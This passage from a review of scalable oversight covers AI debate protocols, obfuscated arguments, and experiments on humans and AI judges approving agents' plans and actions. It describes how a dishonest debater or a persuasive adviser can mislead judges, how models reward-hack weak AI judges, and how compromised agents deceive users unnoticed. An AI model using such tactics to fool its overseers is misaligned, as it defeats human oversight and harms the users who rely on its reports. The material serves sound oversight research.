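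This works only if Bob knows where the flaw is or can tell which half contains it. The overseer must also see step 11 itself, because Alice could describe it misleadingly. Irving and colleagues make the same point about evidence in general, with the example that two debaters can't usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody shows the coin.

The dispute can also be narrowed only if at least one half of the plan is unsafe by itself. The payroll plan meets this condition because a single step makes it unsafe. But suppose an invoice plan copies raw rows into report.csv at step 3 and sends the file to the auditor at step 14. Alice can truthfully say that steps 1–8 and steps 9–16 are each harmless by themselves, which leaves Bob with no half to dispute.

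Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty when checking a long simulation by requiring Alice to state the result at the halfway point as well as at the end. For the invoice plan, she would have to say what report.csv contains after step 8. If she says "only totals", Bob disputes the first half, and three more moves lead to step 3, where the overseer sees raw rows going into the file. If she admits that it contains raw rows, Bob disputes the second half, and the debate ends at step 14. Debate can therefore catch cumulative violations, provided that the debaters know which facts to track from step to step.

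Irving and colleagues say that training AIs to act in the world, where each action depends on the result of the one before, requires a separate debate for every action.

### What the complexity theorem promises

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast program that never errs. Alone, the program can solve problems in the class P, which are those that can be solved quickly. If one AI gives it solutions to check, it can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions can be verified quickly. If two AIs debate in front of it and play perfectly, it can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

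In symbols, Alice is right about a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where H is the judge's verdict. There is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob answers, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. One of their examples is counting all the primes below an enormous number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for half of it, Bob disputes one half, and they continue until the judge has a single number to test.

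The paper presents this as an analogy, since no real AI plays perfectly and no human judge is free of error. It raises particular concern about people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

*AI Safety via Debate* reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the game. An agent that has to record the details of its plan before anyone questions them should likewise be easier to catch.

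### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played all the roles. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block these tricks. For instance, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know what had been said since the statement.

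They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but neither can find the step. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, arguing that it has no prime factors below X and none above X other than itself. Bob can run a quick test which proves that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her two claims about factors must be false. To tell which, he would have to start factoring the number, which nobody can do for large enough numbers.

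Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs, and they could not tell these apart from honest arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, makes it sound like something an honest person would say, and builds on it. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has a set of false claims that can support almost anything.

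Suppose Bob knows from a trial run that the 16-step plan made payroll public, but doesn't know which step caused it. At each of the four moves, he has to guess which half contains the bad step, so he reaches it with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, which is no better than opening one step at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude more generally that one can trust an argument only if a random search would expose any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

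Rejecting every long argument would be safe, but it would also rule out honest arguments, which can be just as long. If a safety argument depends on 100 steps all being right and the judge is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 37% sure of the whole argument, assuming the errors are independent. Almost any step she checks will be fine, whether or not the argument is honest.

It is unclear how many agent plans are like this. If an agent deliberately put raw rows in a file, a second copy of the same model could probably find them. Harm that arises from thousands of small changes, none of them meant to be harmful, seems closer to the factoring example.

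### Two repairs and their conditions

The 2018 theorem assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. In its protocols, the honest side can win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is. A human training a model to draft contracts, for example, would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

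Debate requires that the debaters can write out their complete reasoning in steps a human could check. The human checks very little of it, but all of it has to exist so that an honest opponent can point to a specific step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that this can be infeasible, because the version that humans can check may be far too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

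Agents partly meet this condition already. Their trajectories are complete written records, so a debate about what an agent *did* can always end with checking a line in the log. But the log usually doesn't record why the auditor was entitled to a certain file, and an argument about that could be much longer than the log.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscation by changing Bob's task. Alice still divides her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. A human judges the last claim. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and she earns it only if she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low.

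Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Obfuscating therefore barely helps her, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

An honest Alice also has to be able to win, and this requires two things. She must be able to answer every sub-claim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some small number ρ:

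P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4.

Safety arguments for plans can easily fail this condition. If a plan is safe only when all q of its parts are safe, the chance of a fault can be as high as qε, so ρ equals q, its worst possible value. Backup protections lower ρ. If a sandbox and a permission check would each stop a leak, both must fail before the conclusion changes, and ρ is only 1. A debate of this kind would therefore favour plans that stay safe when one thing goes wrong.

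The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The authors consider this erring on the side of safety, but it means an overseer would turn down some good plans. The bound on Bob's effort also grows with 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few sub-claims at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

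These results treat the human's judgement of the last step as correct by definition, so they don't cover an overseer who reads step 11, with the payroll folder open to anyone, and approves it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both figures have to be supplied for each application, and for an approval dialog they would have to come from experiments with real users. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI has to prove its claims to the judge. These protocols don't need an opponent, but they still need reliable human answers.

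### Trials with human judges

Early trials of one- or two-turn debates brought no significant gain. The first clear successes came from reading-comprehension tests in which the judge could not see the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) asked judges to choose between two answers to hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, had read the story and could reveal short quotations that the system certified as exact. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models.

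Both teams compared debate with a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could question the adviser but heard no opposing side.

Later trials replaced questions about a hidden text with questions about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a total of 507 people in experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

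| Trial | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% before the debate, 51% before the adviser | 49% | 58% |

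Debate beat the single adviser every time, but the judges in the last row still chose the right answer only 58% of the time, when guessing between the two answers would give 50%. This was a statistically significant improvement on where they began, but an overseer who was wrong two times in five would be of little use. Some of the low accuracy must be due to the short debates and the deliberately misinformed judges. The lack of any text to quote from probably contributed too, since a judge who can't check either side has to go by which one sounds right.

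Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a useful signal of accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An overseer could use such a threshold to decide which cases need a closer look.

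An agent that submits a plan and explains why it is fine is in the same position as the single adviser. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in the single-adviser condition to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that making the adviser more persuasive reduced judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive increased it.

These advisers argued for the wrong side half the time because the researchers told them to, but most real agents may not try to mislead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose its own answer in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The AI judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. In a debate where one side could choose its answer, the judges were much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

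### Results with AI judges

The same study by Kenton and colleagues is the broadest test of AI judges, with nine tasks and about five million model calls. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine tasks. Debate was clearly better than no help only on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. On mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over no help. Judges who could read the whole article did better than judges who heard a debate about it.

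Trials with newer models have given mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models they tested without implanting a belief changed little. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to give in, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong.

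Debate may be more useful for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training in which an AI judge assigns the reward, so the model may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task (reward hacking). With a deliberately weakened judge, the model learned best when the judge read an answer, a critique and a rebuttal, and worst when it read only the answer. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

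### From science-fiction stories to plans

A judge who can't see the story resembles an overseer who has only a plan's gist, and the certified quotations resemble lines from the agent's log. The reading trials therefore give evidence about the first way a danger can get past an overseer, which is that the summary omits it. Two well-informed opponents can recover much of what a summary left out.

The trials give much less evidence about a reader who overlooks a danger in a plan she can read in full. The nearest comparison is with tasks where the judge sees everything. On those tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that judges with help did little or no better than judges working alone. None of the trials covers a danger that arises only when an agent carries out its plan.

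The trials also leave out the hardest part of the overseer's job, which is knowing what to ask. Each story came with a prewritten question, and the judge knew that one of the two answers was wrong. "Does report.csv contain raw rows?" would make a good debate question, but an overseer who thought to ask it would hardly need a debate to answer it. An overseer usually has to ask whether anything at all is wrong with a plan, and for most plans the answer is no.

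The accuracy figures mean something different when few plans are unsafe. If an overseer using debate correctly judges 88% of safe plans and 88% of unsafe ones, then in a batch of 1,000 invoice plans with 20 leaks, she would stop about 18 leaks and reject about 118 good plans. This could well be worthwhile for confidential data, particularly if a rejected plan only goes to a second reviewer. But trials with equal numbers of true and false answers cannot show whether judges would stay as alert when only one plan in fifty is bad.

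### Critics that point to a flaw

An AI critic is simpler than a debater. It reads the work once and reports what seems wrong. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of debate, an AI has written a large change to a program, and a reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to whether the company's servers run the version of a library that the documentation describes. A human can look that up in a minute without understanding the program. A good critique likewise gives an overseer something small and definite to check.

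Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) found that model-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), that work also showed that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics keep up as models improve.

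Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position it had not chosen, and the judge could see the whole problem. The experiment therefore resembles plan review more closely than the reading trials do.

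The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with the proposer alone, and it rejected about the same share of right answers. The pairs that benefited included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second proposer did not help as much.

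In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish that a critic helps only when it is better at this than the judge, as the authors acknowledge, but the idea is plausible. Where critics did help, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, which suggests that they mostly adopted its verdict. A judge that does this will also miss what the critic misses, and the critics approved bad answers more often than they invented faults in good ones.

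Continuing the debate after a single critique changed few verdicts and did not improve accuracy, whereas in the training experiment the rebuttal helped a weak judge. This is good news for approving one plan at a time, since one critique takes fewer resources to produce than a debate and less time to read.

The most worrying result is that having a critic can make a judge check answers for itself less often. Elasky and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that gained nothing from a critic, reached the right verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. It had begun to summarise what the two sides said instead of testing it. The researchers recommend measuring, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge still checks what it is told.

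## Experiments on approving an agent's plans and actions

In practice, few approvals come with a debate or a critic. A person reads an agent's request, decides in well under a minute and goes back to other work. Several recent experiments have put people in roughly this position and counted how often they accepted requests or plans that the researchers knew were faulty.

### Four screens for the same requests

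Hossain and colleagues, who devised the invoice example, tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice cases, each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and came from jobs of up to 12 steps.

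The first screen described the pending action in a few words. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. It showed the user's instruction first, word for word, and stated what the action would amount to just above the buttons. For the invoice job, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare the statement with the instruction's "summary totals only". The reviewer could also open the log entries behind the statement.

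| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Between the first screen and the last, unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points and legitimate approvals by only 6, so the volunteers got better at telling the two apart and did not just become stricter. Most of the improvement came from having more facts, but it isn't clear which facts helped most, because the third screen added the instruction and the log together. Some reviewers may only have needed a reminder of what the user had forbidden.

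The benefit of the last step is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the rearranged version. After adjusting for differences between people and between cases, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the rearrangement may have made no difference. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before collecting the data. The groups were also so small that one volunteer who approved everything would account for five points of a group's unsafe approval rate.

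Volunteers took at least twice as long with the two fuller screens as with the short description, and rated them much more demanding. If an agent asks for approval 30 times during a job, 33 seconds each time adds up to about 17 minutes.

Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Some of these were local violations, of which volunteers approved 7 of 40 with the fourth screen and 10 of 40 with the log. They missed these violations even though they could see both the user's rule and the argument that broke it. No summary had left anything out, and nothing had changed after approval.

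When a violation came from a dependency across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests, whichever of the two fuller screens they used. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed to explain a chain that runs through several files. But that 23% approval rate is close to the fourth screen's overall rate and well below the log's, so these cases don't seem to have been unusually hard. The rearrangement brought no improvement on them, though with so few decisions that could be chance.

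### The tracker behind the fourth screen

The statements above the buttons were always correct in the experiment, but in real use a program has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues use their monitor, which tracks each file's ancestry from a record of the agent's calls and their effects, not from the agent's own account of its work. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's rules and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The result can go to the approval screen or to a gate that blocks the action without asking anyone.

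The researchers tested this program separately, without human reviewers. Of 120 points where an agent was about to break a rule, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It also raised five false alarms on 120 matching legitimate cases.

With its memory of earlier steps removed, the program caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. With the links between files removed, it caught 48. When it gave general warnings about sensitive actions instead of comparing actions with the user's own rules, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

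The gate was tested on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Out of 120 runs containing an attack, it reduced the number in which the agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate jobs with the gate in place.

On these figures, the program did better than the volunteers, who stopped 76% of unsafe requests with the best screen and refused 14% of legitimate ones. But the two tests used different cases, and the program relies on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the program caught only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced completed legitimate work to 76.7%. Real software may well leave such gaps. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate decide the cases it can settle and sending the unknown ones to a person, with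 the missing evidence clearly marked.

Reviewers may also come to trust the ledger too much. If the tracker misses the copying of the raw rows, the statement above the buttons will make the action look harmless, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on it may do worse than one with a plain log. Hossain and colleagues say the next study needs to give reviewers wrong or incomplete statements and see whether they notice.

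### Trust in whole plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people oversee an agent's plans as well as its individual actions. In a simulation where no real money moved, 248 paid online participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action, do both or do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

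Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers counted trust as justified if the plan had the top quality rating, and distrust as justified otherwise. By this measure, participants were right about the flawed plans 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and group, and about the sound plans 75% to 97% of the time.

That looks like a talent for recognising good plans, but somebody who trusted every plan would score 0% on the flawed ones and 100% on the sound ones. The participants came close to doing this. In the group that could neither edit plans nor correct actions, an average of 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. The results for this group, task by task, were:

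| Task | Plan quality, out of 5 | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Ordinary readers could not be blamed for missing some of the flaws. The currency plan included both exchanges but put them under one numbered step. The agent turned each numbered step into one action, so it skipped an exchange. A tutorial had explained the format, but anyone checking whether the plan covered the request would have found nothing missing. The credit card plan was also flawed, but the agent usually got the right result from it. People who trusted that plan to work were mostly right about the outcome, but the scoring counted them as wrong.

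The low scores on flawed plans therefore make people's judgment of them look worse than it was. But trust was still a very poor predictor of success, since it stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, and a newer agent would probably not omit a currency exchange because of bad numbering. But people may be no better at judging a newer agent's plans. Those plans should contain fewer errors, though they are also likely to read more convincingly.

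Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Between 10% and 13% of them ended up with both currency exchanges done, compared with nobody in the groups that couldn't edit. But the average quality of all three sound plans fell. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", which was the right decision for the three sound ones.

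### A good plan and a bad trip

The trip to Japan is the most useful of the six tasks because the plan was fine. The user wanted to leave on 1 October and return on the 7th, visit a list of sights, see the deer park in Nara on the 4th, and stay in hotels costing no more than 10,000 yen a night. While carrying out the plan, the agent had to choose from several suggested itineraries, and it often picked one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found this mistake in the plan, because the agent hadn't chosen an itinerary yet.

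Some participants had a second chance to catch the problem during execution, when they could approve each action, send the agent feedback or specify a different action themselves. Among those who had not been able to edit the plan, this control raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. More than three-quarters of the trips still came out wrong, even with a person approving every action.

To catch the error, participants had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained 11 details. The step "Choose an itinerary" was reasonable, so someone following only the gist would have had no reason to stop there. The mistake occurred during execution, and most of the people who could have corrected it missed it.

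Across all six tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a top-rated plan led to a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got at least one detail wrong. In almost all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action.

### Getting people to examine a plan

If people trust plausible plans by default, one possible remedy is to make them answer a question about the plan before they can approve it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each task came with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen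 if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

People who considered the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered what might fail. But they did not do reliably better than people who answered no question, so it is hard to conclude that asking about assumptions helps.

The result is harder to interpret because a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, contradicts the raw figures. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, and it finds that people were more accurate, not less, on tasks with planted errors. These reversals could mean that somebody swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the second analysis, but the published account doesn't show whether this happened.

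Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination brought no reliable gain. Interviews with another 12 people suggest a simpler problem, which is that many people don't focus on the plan to begin with. Before they reached any question, four of the 12 started with the plan, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference.

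People do better when the plan is short, complete and the only thing to judge. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans that listed every movement of a robot carrying balls between rooms. Participants correctly judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans written by GPT-4o, or 76%. Half of the GPT-4o plans were wrong.

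With explanations, the average rose to 1.76. However, each explanation told participants whether the plan was correct, and why, before they decided. The result mainly shows that people usually accept the right answer when someone tells them, though they still got about one plan in eight wrong. It is not evidence that an AI's own explanation of its plan would help, since that explanation could be wrong.

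In another condition, participants chose a step from which the AI should rewrite the plan. They averaged 1.38, lower than without the rewrite, although the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the rewrite had fixed the plan and examined it less critically. An overseer who sends a plan back for changes could easily make the same assumption.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, watched 13 staff members at an industry research lab repair plans for a team of AI agents. All used language models every day and, on average, reported strong habits of checking the output. Ten went through the plan thoroughly before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. Sessions lasted from 70 to 171 minutes, and participants checked less carefully as they went on, moving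 from inspecting intermediate results to accepting output that looked plausible. So even people who start by reading the details may not keep doing so for two hours.

### Rules written in advance

An overseer could also decide what to allow before the agent starts, when she isn't in the middle of a job and has no button to click. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with approving each action as it came up. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

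One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven extras, to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the extras, compared with 59.6% for people who decided every action and 53.9% for people with the AI reviewer. The adjusted gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 points respectively, but the second was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group only, after the initial random assignment. The results were similar without them, though that left only 16 people in the group.

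The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the agent asked. When it did, they approved 67% of the extra actions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead under the rules.

The clearest case is private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts to read it without stopping anything the day's tasks required, yet only ten of the 35 people in the rules group chose "never". Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the agent read the private messages.

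It is not clear why people approved more after writing rules. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it. But that can't be the whole explanation. For spending, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of the people who decided every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful, but the study did not test this.

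These approvals were not necessarily mistakes, because an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome. At least 84% of each of the three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to regard as a failure of oversight. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake either. The approval rates for extras therefore do not measure unsafe approvals, unlike the rates in the four-screen experiment, where the user had forbidden the outcome.

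The AI reviewer referred every extra action to a person, as a perfect filter would, but people approved almost half of them. That result is still discouraging for any system that sends doubtful cases to a person. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company could not have learned from users' sense of control that one design protected them less.

### When nobody is looking for a problem

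The participants in the experiments above all had a plan or an action to judge, whereas those in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) were just trying to get a job done. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks in areas such as healthcare, hiring and software development, with help from an agent that an attacker had supposedly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yet 75.3% felt confident in their ability to notice risks from AI.

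Li and colleagues argue that when people delegate work, they shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done. This may explain part of the contrast with Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest screen. Those volunteers were acting as reviewers, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, each encountered only one, in the middle of a coding session. The three studies differ in many other ways, but people probably notice much less when checking isn't their main task.

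Li and colleagues found that security warnings often *increased* trust in the agent, because users took them as a sign of transparency. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) found that human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative website designs, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

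### Would experts do better?

Most of these participants were volunteers or online workers judging somebody else's affairs. An accountant who approves payments knows things they don't, but how much that would help depends on the danger. In the four-screen experiment, both of the fuller screens showed the user's rule. To catch the problem with report.csv, participants had to compare that rule with the contents of a file, so an accountant would have had little advantage over a careful stranger.

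Expertise should matter more when the user has stated no rule and only a specialist would recognise why a step is harmful. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study that included such a step. The researchers planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis for 20 participants to review, five of them in both the plan and the finished notebook. One step removed everybody who had never used Copilot, an AI assistant, from data about its adoption. Nobody can calculate an adoption rate without the people who didn't adopt Copilot, though removing them sounds like routine tidying. A good analyst could notice the problem from one line of the plan. The other three defects appeared only in the notebook, and reviewers could find them only by checking a claim against its evidence, so even an expert could not have found them from the gist.

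Direct comparisons suggest that experts have at most a modest advantage over others. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, reports that when the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors went wrong in 66.0% of cases and online workers in 75.5%. Li and colleagues found that a habit of scepticism protected people from a deceptive agent better than technical knowledge did. People with technical backgrounds were sometimes *more* susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its content.

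Experts in a real job also review the same agent for months, which a single session can't reproduce. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Some of this change could reflect deserved trust, but it is a reason not to assume that practice makes reviewers more watchful.

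Real reviewers would also see far fewer violations than the volunteers did. If one request in 50 broke the rules, an approver who performed like the volunteers with the fourth screen would raise about nine false alarms for every real catch, and she might reasonably start paying less attention. An expert familiar with normal work could probably avoid many of those false alarms, which might help her stay attentive as much as any improvement to the screen would.

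## Experiments on checking a finished task from a summary

Many people give an agent a job, do something else and check the result when they come back, rather than reviewing its requests while it works. This is too late for an action that nobody can undo, but it often suits research, drafts and calculations. Once the task is finished, the full record exists, including anything that went wrong during execution. A mistake can still go uncaught if the summary omits it or the overseer overlooks it.

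*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of checking in three linked studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. The agent's record of its work contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

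### Small errors in everyday jobs

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. The rest turned out as follows:

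| Job | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to the appetizer section, though its heading was on the screen.

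The errors in the aquarium job were harder to notice. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants caught this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

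These counts cover the errors that remained after both the person and the agent had worked on the task, so they don't show what share of errors people overlooked. Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One received five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough", which was reasonable for tuna recipes. An estimated price is more worrying, because a total based on a guess looks just as exact as one based on real prices.

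### The process looked reasonable

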